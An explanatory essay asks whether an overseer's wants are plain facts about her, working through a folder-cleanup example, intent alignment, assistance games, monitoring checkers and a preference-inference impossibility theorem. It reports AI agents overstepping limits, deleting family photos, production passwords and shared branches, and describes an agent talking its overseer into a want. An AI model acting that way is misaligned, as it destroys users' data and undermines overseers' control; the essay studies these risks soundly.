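# Whether questions about what an overseer wants reduce to factual questions about the overseer

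## What is being asked when an AI asks what its overseer wants?

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Nearly all of its methods depend at some point on a person who judges what a system has done. This person, called the overseer, is also the one whose wishes the AI should serve. She may be a user who gave the system a job, a developer who decides how a model should behave, or a paid rater who compares answers.

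Some of what an overseer judges has little to do with her, such as whether a program crashes on empty input, and she can be wrong about it. She also judges whether the program is the one she had in mind, and that answer seems to depend on her. On one view, this difference matters less than it appears to, because what a person wants is a fact about a human mind, and oversight can check it the way it checks for a bug. Whether this view is right matters a good deal now that people give AI agents whole jobs in a single sentence and leave the details open.

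### Judging work that is hard to judge

Judging AI work is difficult even without any puzzle about wants. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, introduced the problem with a robot that cleans an office. We might like the robot to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so training relies on quicker signals, like whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on these signals, even though the user would be unhappy if she inspected the office closely. How happy she would be after a detailed inspection is already a fact about a person, but it is usually a hypothetical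 one because she never does the inspection.

Later work is concerned less with overseers' limited time than with AI systems that are more skilled than their overseers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. The usual remedy is to have AI help with the judging. In debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judge decides between them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the goal as feedback as good as the human could give if, among other things, she understood all the reasons the AI had for its output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results so far as promising but mixed, with debate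 helping only where one side knows things the other doesn't. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a frontier lab using these protocols in production.

To test whether a method works, researchers need to know the right answers independently of it. Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult, then marked their choices against an answer key. There is no such key for what a person wants, or at least none is available.

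### Trying to do what she wants

Paul Christiano (2018) gave a much-discussed definition of alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*: an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." H is the overseer, and the definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, or know too little about H's preferences to see that a side effect would upset her, and still count as aligned. Learning everything about H would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

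The definition can be read in two ways, and Christiano is explicit about which he intends. Suppose the AI believes H likes apples and goes out to buy some, when in fact H prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, the AI is trying to do what H wants only if there is some particular thing she wants and the AI is trying to do that thing. It isn't, because she doesn't want apples. On the *de dicto* reading, which is Christiano's, the AI is aiming at whatever H wants, under that description, so it is aligned even though it is mistaken about what that is. An aligned AI can also be mistaken about whether to ask H which fruit she wants. It decides by estimating how much the choice matters to her, how likely its own guess is to be right and how annoying the interruption would be, and it can get any of these wrong.

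Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise," partly because nobody quite knows what it means for a machine to try to do something. He considers the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic. He counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem, because nobody will be able to build an AI that does what H wants until the phrase is clearer. Three years later, in an interview with Daniel Filan, he used a narrower name for the property, "intent alignment," but its definition still relied on the verb "want."

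On the *de dicto* reading, an AI can be honestly mistaken about what H wants, but only if there is a fact for it to be mistaken about. An AI that chooses apples for H is mistaken if H prefers oranges. If H has never thought about fruit, or would say "oranges" only because the AI had just praised them, it's much less clear that the AI is right or wrong about anything. The definition refers to whatever H wants, so its usefulness depends on what, if anything, that is.

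### Mara's folder

Suppose Mara runs a project and tells an AI agent to clean up the project's shared folder. The folder holds the current files, many early drafts, and an archive from a previous phase. The agent can list every file and see when someone last opened it, but it can't tell from the disk what Mara wants.

Requests like hers are a common worry for developers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, illustrates a misunderstood task with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The AI Incident Database lists a similar case. According to its entry, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported in February 2026 that he had asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and that it deleted roughly 15 years of family photos, which he later recovered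 with help from Apple support. In a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent explained that its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. If so, its mistake was about a folder and could be found without asking what his wife wanted. Suppose instead that Mara's agent handles files flawlessly and that only what she wants is in doubt.

The question *Did she mean the old archive too?* is about what she intended by the instruction at the time she gave it.

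*Would she mind if the agent deleted the early drafts?* This question is about her present preference, which she can have even if she wasn't thinking about the drafts when she typed, because people can mind losing things they never thought about.

*Would she, on reflection, rather keep everything?* Perhaps she doesn't care about the drafts today, but would if she remembered last year's argument with a client over who had proposed what. She endorses an action or outcome if she approves of it after considering it. Since she hasn't considered keeping everything, the agent would have to work out what she'd say if she did, which is called idealisation.

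If an agent praises tidy folders and its overseer then says she wants one, is that what she wants? She isn't lying, and she may well be pleased with the result, but this is an influenced preference, meaning that the agent helped create the want it is about to satisfy.

All of these can differ, even for one person on a single afternoon. Mara meant the whole folder, including the archive. She wouldn't mind losing the drafts. If she thought about the client for ten minutes, she would keep everything. If the agent wrote her two cheerful paragraphs about the benefits of a clean directory, she would ask for only the current files. "Whatever Mara wants" could therefore mean several things, and the agent would delete different files depending on which one it aimed at.

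The research literature often doesn't specify which sense of "what the overseer wants" it means. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) says oversight should yield a training signal that reflects "human values and intentions," grouping the two together. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the fullest attempt to distinguish the candidates, separating instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) still described these targets as often confused, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed finding a suitable "alignment target" among the basic difficulties of scalable oversight.

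Developers' guidance to their models combines several senses of "want." *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic intends for its models, tells Claude to attend to a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and background standards she might never think to mention. It accepts reliance on the AI where the person "would endorse" it "on reflection," and warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. This is sensible advice for an assistant, but it leaves the weighing to the assistant's judgment when, as with Mara, a person's desires conflict with what she would endorse on reflection.

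An AI can often avoid the choice. For a user who wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to archive them instead, and show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. That would serve Mara well too, because an archived draft can be restored whatever she turns out to want. For the same reason, the tactic doesn't reveal what she wants, and it no longer works when a step can't be undone.

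### Four tests for the reduction

The reduction is the claim that a question about what a person wants is only a question of fact about that person. Hardly anyone would deny that facts about Mara bear on what should happen to her drafts. The reduction makthe stronger claim that once those facts are known, there is nothing further to interpret or decide. To be true, and useful to an agent deciding whether to delete the drafts, it has to pass four tests.

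**Determinacy** means that the facts about the person fix one answer. This fails if Mara never thought about the archive and nothing in her plans or habits settles whether "the folder" included it. Such cases are not unusual. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are typically partial, pieces of larger plans that people fill in as they go, and infers that a fast-moving AI could face choices that the person's intention only partly guides.

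**Detectability** requires that evidence someone could actually obtain would show which answer is right. This fails if Mara had a view about the archive when she typed, told nobody, and has since forgotten it. Watching what she does may not help much either. Gabriel describes a known problem with inferring goals from behaviour, which is that many different goals would make the same behaviour optimal at any moment. For example, Mara's neat filing fits a love of order and a fear of her boss equally well.

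**Independence** means the answer doesn't depend on anyone asking, or on what the AI does. This fails if Mara didn't want a tidy folder until the agent's praise made her want one. In his interview with Filan, Christiano raised a version of this worry about whole societies: a society that goes down a bad path ends up "by construction" happy with where it is, and nobody is outside it to call that a mistake.

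The answer has **authority** if it settles what the AI should do on the person's behalf. It lacks authority if Mara really does want the drafts gone this afternoon, because she is furious with the colleague who wrote them. Gabriel asks why revealed preferences should have any "weight or authority" over what an AI does, given how often people choose badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences in general as evidence about a person's values, and so as the wrong thing to aim at directly.

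*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive." These are failures of different tests. An underspecified want is not fully determinate. A misinformed or harmful want may be determinate, but its authority is in doubt. Adaptive wants change to fit a person's circumstances, so independence becomes a problem once the AI is one of those circumstances.

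The first three tests are easy to confuse because something like a crash passes all of them. The program fails on empty input, anyone can run it and see, and it would have failed whether or not anyone looked. With Mara, each test can hold without the next. Her forgotten view about the archive was a definite fact, so determinacy holds, but no search of her email will recover it. The one dependence is that evidence can't show which answer is right unless one of them is, yet evidence can look just as good when none is. Mara might say "yes, the archive too" all five times she is asked a question, and "no" all five times she is asked it in different words.

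A want can be determinate and detectable without being independent of the AI. Once the agent has persuaded Mara, she has a definite wish and will tell anyone who asks. An auditor who checked the agent's report of her wants that evening would find it accurate, and would have no reason to suspect, from the report alone, that the agent had produced the want it reported. A want can also be wholly independent of the AI and still lack authority. Mara's anger at her colleague, for example, may be years older than the agent.

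An overseer's answer can also have authority when there was no determinate fact about what she wanted. Suppose the agent asks about the archive, and Mara, who has never considered it, shrugs and says "oh, delete it." She had no earlier want to report, but it's her project, so the agent would normally be right to act on what she said.

These problems don't affect the four questions about Mara's folder equally. Her intention is the most secure on independence, because nothing the agent says on Wednesday can change what she meant on Tuesday. It can change what she remembers meaning, which makes the fact harder to detect but doesn't alter it. What she would endorse on reflection is less likely to be determinate, since different ways of reflecting might lead her to different conclusions. So if the reduction holds for any question, "did you mean the archive too?" is a good candidate.

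## Why treat it as an ordinary factual question?

Mara's agent can't find out from the disk whether she meant the old archive. Defenders of the reduction reply that the information still exists in Mara's head, where it is hard to get at, as a file on an unplugged drive would be.

A person's state of mind is part of the world. When Mara typed her instruction, she had certain plans, remembered some of the folder's contents and had forgotten the rest, and was disposed to react in particular ways to particular losses. "She meant only the current files" is a claim about that state, and "She would object if the archive were lost" is a claim about a disposition, which many things without minds also have. Just as a program can have a bug that nobody has triggered, Mara can be someone who would hate to lose the archive even when nobody touches it.

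A fact about a person isn't always up to her. Mara can't decide not to have a headache, for example. People resist treating wants as facts of this kind because wants seem to be up to the person who has them, but Mara can be wrong about what she wants. She might tell the agent she'll never miss the drafts, then be miserable without them a week later. It's hard to call that a mistake unless there was a fact for her to be mistaken about.

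If anything settles what Mara wants, it is probably the facts about her. But those facts may not determine a single answer, just as the exact number of hairs on a man's head may not settle whether he is bald.

A claim about what someone wants also predicts how she will react, so her reactions can refute it. If Mara wants only the temporary files deleted, she should accept a list of temporary files and object to one that includes the archive. Programmers often object to what coding agents do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann et al., 2026) collects real coding sessions and sorts these objections into corrections, in which the user redirects the work or supplies something missing; rejections, in which she undoes or refuses it; and failure reports, in which she says the output is broken. Rejections of working code are better evidence of what the user wants than failure reports, which are mostly evidence about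 the program. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter even though the user kept correcting it.

A stubborn agent could explain away any protest by deciding that Mara is in a bad mood. Scientists can protect a favourite hypothesis in the same way, and the remedy in both cases is to draw more predictions from the hypothesis until the excuses become implausible. A more serious difficulty is working out which claim a protest refutes. If Mara is horrified to find the archive gone, she clearly minds now, but she may still have meant to get rid of it, having forgotten what was in it. Reactions therefore test claims about her preferences more directly than claims about her intentions.

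People also work out what others want in everyday life without a theory of value. An assistant told to clear out the stationery cupboard throws away the dried-up pens, keeps the passport behind them and asks about the box of invoices. Researchers who grade AI agents rely on the same competence. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a grading model compares what a coding agent did with the user's "effective mandate," meaning what a reasonable user would understand herself to have authorised. It also assesses whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed when reading through all the changes.

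What a reasonable user would want isn't necessarily what Mara wants, though. The assistant keeps the passport because nearly everyone would want it kept, and because people shouldn't throw out someone else's documents without asking, whatever the owner wants. Some of what looks like insight into Mara's wishes is therefore ordinary courtesy. The success of human assistants shows that these questions usually have workable answers, but it is weaker evidence that the answers come from facts about the particular person.

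### Wants as a hidden number

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expressed the factual view mathematically. Its model and the models developed from it are now usually called assistance games. A human and a robot act in the same world, and a parameter, θ, represents what the human wants. The value of θ is drawn at random at the start from a distribution both players know, and then stays fixed. Only the human sees it. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the robot can do well only by working out what the human wants and serving that goal.

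It works the goal out by watching what she does. After seeing an action *a*, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / [sum over every possible θ′ of P(a | θ′) × P(θ′)]

In words, a goal becomes more probable if someone with that goal would have been likely to act as she did.

The agent considers two hypotheses, that Mara wants the archive kept and that she wants it gone. From the wording of her request, it starts with a 30% probability on "kept." It then notices that she opened two archive files this month. Suppose a person who wanted the archive kept would do that with probability 0.6, and a person who wanted it gone with probability 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "kept" and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for "gone," so the probability of "kept" rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%.

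The agent should then choose the action with the highest expected value, given its belief. Suppose removing an unwanted archive is worth 1 to Mara and losing a wanted one is worth −20. Even at the original 30%, deletion has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5.3. The agent should delete without asking only if the probability of "kept" is below 1 in 21, just under 5%. This is an advantage of the approach, because the agent's caution follows from the calculation and nobody has to add a special rule about archives.

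The game also explains why people teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better to give up 0.02 and send the clearer signal by making one of each. A robot that assumed she was acting alone would wrongly infer from this that she valued the two items equally.

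Figures like 0.6 and 0.1 come from a model of how people with a given goal behave, and somebody has to supply that model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection couldn't tell similar goals apart, so the best setting lay in between. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve such games without assuming a rational human. The robot still needs some model of the human, and a later impossibility result shows that it can't infer that model from her behaviour alone.

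The game assumes the rest of the factual view. θ has one value (determinacy), it is fixed before the robot acts (independence), and the robot's reward is the same as the human's (authority). Only detectability is left as a problem for the players. The mathematics therefore shows how an AI should behave if wants are like this, but it is not evidence that they are. Even if they are, critics object that a robot that had fully learned θ would have no further reason to defer to the human.

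### Asking whether she would object

Perhaps nobody needs a complete θ for Mara, as long as some system can answer particular questions about her. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024) makes the best case for this. It responds to a common assumption in alignment research that a powerful AI must aim at a person's "values on reflection" or it will violate something she cares about but forgot to mention. The standard example is an AI that removes your grandmother from a burning house and kills her in the process.

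Carlsmith points out that people avoid flagrantly violating one another's wishes every day while knowing very little about one another's values on reflection. Someone rescuing Bob's grandmother only has to consider what "Bob the literal dude" would say if asked, not what an idealised, vastly more intelligent Bob would say. Bob's answer would be obvious, and the AI behaviour people fear most would violate people's wishes just as flagrantly.

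For harder cases, Carlsmith imagines an "honest oracle," an AI that answers questions truthfully and as well as it can. Before the agent deletes anything, Mara could ask the oracle whether the deletion will lead to something she'd immediately regret if she knew about it, and whether there is anything about it that she doesn't know but would want to. She lets the agent proceed only if she likes the answers, which Carlsmith calls gating the AI's behaviour on the answers. Each answer is a prediction about Mara and her folder. The agent doesn't have to share her values, and nobody has to write them down.

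She could even ask what she would think after ten copies of her had debated the matter. Carlsmith suspects that "values on reflection" refers to roughly nothing more than an "empirical pattern" of what she would think under countless hypothetical conditions. He therefore accepts something close to the reduction for "would she object to this?", but he holds that she must still decide which of those conditions to give authority to, which the full reduction denies.

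He grants that an honest oracle could be dangerous or extremely difficult to build, and that "honest" and "manipulative" have unclear boundaries. But he expects those concepts to be simpler than the whole of anyone's values, which seems plausible. The question about what Mara would want to know may be a harder requirement, because to answer it the oracle must already be good at predicting what matters to her.

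A similar but cruder scheme is already in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's commentary, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In one incident behind the design, which could have happened in Mara's project, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches," and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies.

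On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through about nine of 52 real actions that had gone too far, or roughly 17%, though the sample is too small for a precise rate. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the checker had recognised the danger to the files but had misjudged what the overseer wanted, specifically whether something the user said amounted to consent.

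The checker also differs from Carlsmith's oracle in that its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is a rule about permission, so it would block the deletion of an archive even if Mara secretly wanted it gone.

People don't do well as gatekeepers either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Almost any user would have objected to these commands, so the study measured whether testers noticed danger, not whether they knew a particular person's wishes. But it does show that approval can be weak evidence that a user has no objection. Ordinary users approve 97% of prompts, and 86% of the testers approved the dangerous one. If those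 rates carry over to Mara, she is only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a command she has no objection to as one she would object to if she read it properly.

### How often current models get it right

Some people expect AI to get better at working out what an overseer wants with no special effort. In the forum post *Alignment*, Oleg Trott (2024) proposes telling an AI to do what a named person would have wanted after careful thought, and he expects a smarter AI to understand the intended meaning better. Commenters objected that a language model might only produce text that looks like it follows the instruction. That is a fair worry about what the model would do, but the model might still be able to work out what the person would have wanted.

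Improvement has not been smooth so far. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements the user never stated. For example, an agent told to "delete old documents to free up space" should keep active projects and files with no backup. An agent passed only if it met every requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed only 20.5% and 33.7%. These results can't be read as error rates for everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, and the agents couldn't ask questions. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

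The test closest to Mara's folder is in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A user casually asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files: two junk files, two project files, and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the three products that acted without pausing overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%.

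Qu and colleagues also compared paired prompts that were identical except for a paragraph saying what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code never overstepped with the paragraph, but did in 17.1% of runs without it. So when the agent had to infer the bounds, it stayed within them in about five runs out of six, which is respectable but not good enough when a mistake could destroy someone's only copy of something. However, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in anywhere from 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the product around it. What the model can infer about users presumably didn't vary that much, so much of the difference must come from whether the software makes it stop and check.

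In both tests, the researchers decided in advance what the user wanted. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also had two experts confirm that each hidden requirement reflected shared expectations rather than the writer's quirks. This makes the scoring fair, but it also means that a high score shows knowledge of what people generally want, which may differ from what Mara wants.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) comes closer to modelling individuals. It used 89 recorded coding sessions to build a simulation of each user, including what she wanted, how she judged the work and what prompted each request. A judging model rated the simulated replies 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. A simulator given the same goals but no record of what prompted them scored 26.3. These scores are inflated because the simulations were built from the same messages they had to reproduce.

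Their other test is harder to pass that way. They replayed each session with one agent told to repeat whatever the user had objected to and another told to avoid it. The second agent should do better if the simulated user reacts as the real one would. It won 66.3% of the comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. With three rival simulators, the figure was between 50.6% and 55.6%, too close to chance to count. Even so, in about half of its replays, the simulated user in Kim and colleagues' system demanded work that the real user had never requested.

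Surveys offer much larger samples, and how often people repeat their own answers sets a useful ceiling for predictions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a model two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 Americans and had it predict answers it hadn't seen. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model was right 72.8% of the time on a broad survey of social attitudes. Always guessing the most common answer scored 59.3%, and the participants themselves gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The personal information thus closed about two thirds of the gap between those two scores. It didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games with real money, where a model given only demographics did about as well.

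Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got less encouraging results from 19 preregistered studies on new topics. Their models had each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a measure of closeness where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.748, against 0.734 for a model with no personal information, 0.746 for one with demographics only, and 0.629 for random answers. Across people, the correlation between predicted and real answers averaged only 0.20. The two studies score accuracy differently, so 72.8% and 0.748 are not comparable. Both suggest that much of the accuracy in predicting one person's answers comes from knowing how people in general answer, and that personal information helps most when it bears closely on the question.

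Mara's agent has more information than a survey model, since it has her folder, her instruction and perhaps her reactions to earlier clean-ups. It can therefore reasonably predict whether she would mind if it deleted the drafts, at least when the loss would be glaring. The case for the reduction is still strongest for the question "did she mean the old archive too?" Her reactions test that less directly, but the agent can ask her straight away, and her intention is fixed before the agent acts, like θ in the original game. Her reflective judgment, by contrast, depends on which hypothetical reflection she chooses to trust, as Carlsmith allows. The original game cannot represent the wish for a tidy folder that the agent talked her into, because nothing the robot does in that game can change θ.

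## Do the facts about behaviour and brain settle what a person wants?

To learn anything from the archive files Mara had opened, her agent needed a model of how people with a given want behave. It couldn't learn that model just by watching Mara, however long it watched. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show which actions serve a person's wants and which are mistakes.

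### Any want fits any behaviour

Their model has three parts. A policy, π, lists what a person would do in every situation she could face. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much she wants it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into the policy. It represents how she goes about getting what she wants, so it includes her skill, her forgetfulness and her bad habits. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

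p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Watching her for longer would add nothing, because the observer could already predict everything she did.

Even so, any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof takes two lines:

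Pick any π and any R, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function goes in.
Then p(R) = π.

A woman orders cake every time she visits a café that also sells fruit. The natural explanation is that she likes cake and plans well. Her reward function gives cake 1 and fruit 0, and her planner picks whatever scores highest. But she might dislike cake and plan perversely, with a reward function that gives cake −1 and fruit 0 and a planner that picks whatever scores lowest. Or she might not care what she eats and order by rote, with a reward function that gives everything 0 and a planner that picks cake regardless. Her orders are the same in every case, but a friend who wanted to please her should buy cake if she likes it, fruit if she hates cake, and needn't buy either if she doesn't care.

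Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, because her answers are also behaviour, and the policy already includes what she tells waiters and writes on questionnaires. Someone who hated cake but always acted against her own preferences would tell everyone she loves it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the theorem among the drawbacks of learning from demonstrations, compared with learning from feedback. Feedback may well be more informative in practice, but a rating is also an action, so inferring what she wants from it still requires assuming some planner.

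Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves a reward function partly undetermined. Doubling every number in R, for example, doesn't change which action is best, so it doesn't matter that nobody can detect the doubling. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. That doesn't resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which can lead to large losses. They measure these losses as regret, the value a person loses because the AI didn't do what was best for her. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever an AI does, its regret would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

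Mara's archive shows where the half comes from. Suppose the agent knows only that keeping the archive is either 1 unit better or 1 unit worse for her than deleting it. If the agent keeps everything or deletes everything, she could end up 1 unit worse off than under the better option. If it keeps half, and half an archive is worth half as much, she loses 0.5 either way. No other choice has a smaller maximum loss.

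### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple explanations, doesn't rule out silly hypotheses about what a person wants, such as the perverse cake-hater. Scientists use the rule to reject most of the endless silly hypotheses that fit their data.

An explanation's complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. If a planner and a reward function explain a person's behaviour, feeding the reward function into the planner produces the person's policy. A program that writes out both needs only one more short step to write out the policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than its simplest explanation.

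An observer who has the policy can also turn it into an explanation with very little code. One way is to add a reward function that is zero everywhere and say that the person acts by rote. Another is to give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then add a planner that picks the highest score. On the second account, Mara has never made a mistake, because she has always wanted to do exactly what she did. Both explanations are useless to an agent trying to help her, yet they are at most a few symbols longer than the simplest one available.

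The correct explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now reverse both parts of the correct explanation:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The behaviour is unchanged, but the person now supposedly wants the reverse of everything she really wants. However complicated she is, this explanation takes only two extra minus signs to write down. A strict version of Occam's razor might still penalise them, because a common formula halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less probable. But which of the two explanations is shorter could depend on quirks of the programming language that have nothing to do with her.

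The choice of language also matters more generally, because someone could design one in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of Mara and every rival account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as flipping a sign or picking the highest score, take little code. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but there is no agreed general definition of "reasonable", so this part of the argument is less solid than the two-line proof. A specially designed language wouldn't help the agent much anyway. To make the correct account of Mara unusually short, it would need a lot of human psychology built into it, and whoever chose it would be telling the agent how to interpret her.

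Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the useless ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would lead the agent away from it. Their main reason is that a correct account has to specify how large each of a person's biases is in each situation, which takes a lot of information. They add that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple method for extracting it from behaviour.

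The conjecture could be false. If people act by wanting things and planning how to get them, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the correct planner and reward function. In that case, the useless explanations would have to include that program and would be slightly longer than the correct one, but the problem of the minus signs would remain.

The choice between R and −R matters when an agent acts on Mara's behalf, because the agent uses the reward function without her planner and would do opposite things under the two. It doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict her. This reasoning may seem to raise the same problem for physics, since a physicist could also shift complexity between the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe, but that shift does no harm to prediction as long as every version predicts the same events.

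### Hidden, or not there at all?

The theorem assumes that the woman in the café has a reward function and a planner, then shows that nobody can recover them from her behaviour. It therefore doesn't show that people have no wants. Two women with identical habits could still differ completely in how they feel about cake.

Armstrong's earlier post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* comes closer to the more radical conclusion. It describes an agent, H, that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a different button until the outsider presses the switch again. Perhaps H wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps H always wanted to press the second, and the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or perhaps the switch changes what H enjoys. The description gives H's whole algorithm but doesn't settle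 which of these accounts is right.

One reader replied that H has no more wants than a retractable pen does when someone clicks it. That seems right about H, and it limits what the example shows about people. Nothing in H could make one account better than the others, whereas Mara has memories, feelings and plans, and she can regret things. The question is whether these are enough to make one account of what she wants better than the others.

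Looking inside a person can help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing as if he holds it. Alice stays in, and the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she'll probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his confidence that he'll probably win, and hope to flatter him by letting him. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when her chances are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and stays in when they are bad.

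This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the algorithm really is the chance of winning, and a brain has no labels. Neuroscientists can add some by noting which activity goes with the things people ask for, work for and enjoy. They might find, for example, that the sight of the counter triggers the café customer's order and that the order has no connection with how cake tastes to her, which would make it much more plausible that she orders by rote. But the labels depend on assuming that people mostly want what they ask for and work for. There may also be no part of the brain that corresponds to "what she wants", because wants may be a summary an onlooker makes of many parts working together. Brain data can rule out many explanations, but someone still has to say what would make a brain state a want.

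### The assumptions people bring

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a normative assumption. It concerns what a person is aiming at, or what counts as a mistake on her part, and we can't learn it by observing her. They compare the problem to David Hume's view that a description of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Many of these are banal. One is that people don't systematically pursue what they hate, which is enough to dismiss the cake-hater. An agent would need many more such assumptions, most of them equally uncontroversial, because one could always invent another case, such as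 a woman who orders by rote on weekdays and from real enthusiasm at weekends.

The assumptions that matter in practice are the disputed ones. Suppose Mara has kept forty old drafts for two years, often complains about them and never deletes any. She may want them gone but tend to put off dull jobs, or she may want them kept but tend to complain. Neither explanation makes her perverse, and her friends might well disagree about which is right.

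Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of such disagreement. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. An agent that deletes the drafts because Mara is "just procrastinating" relies on a disputed assumption, whether or not its developers noticed building it in.

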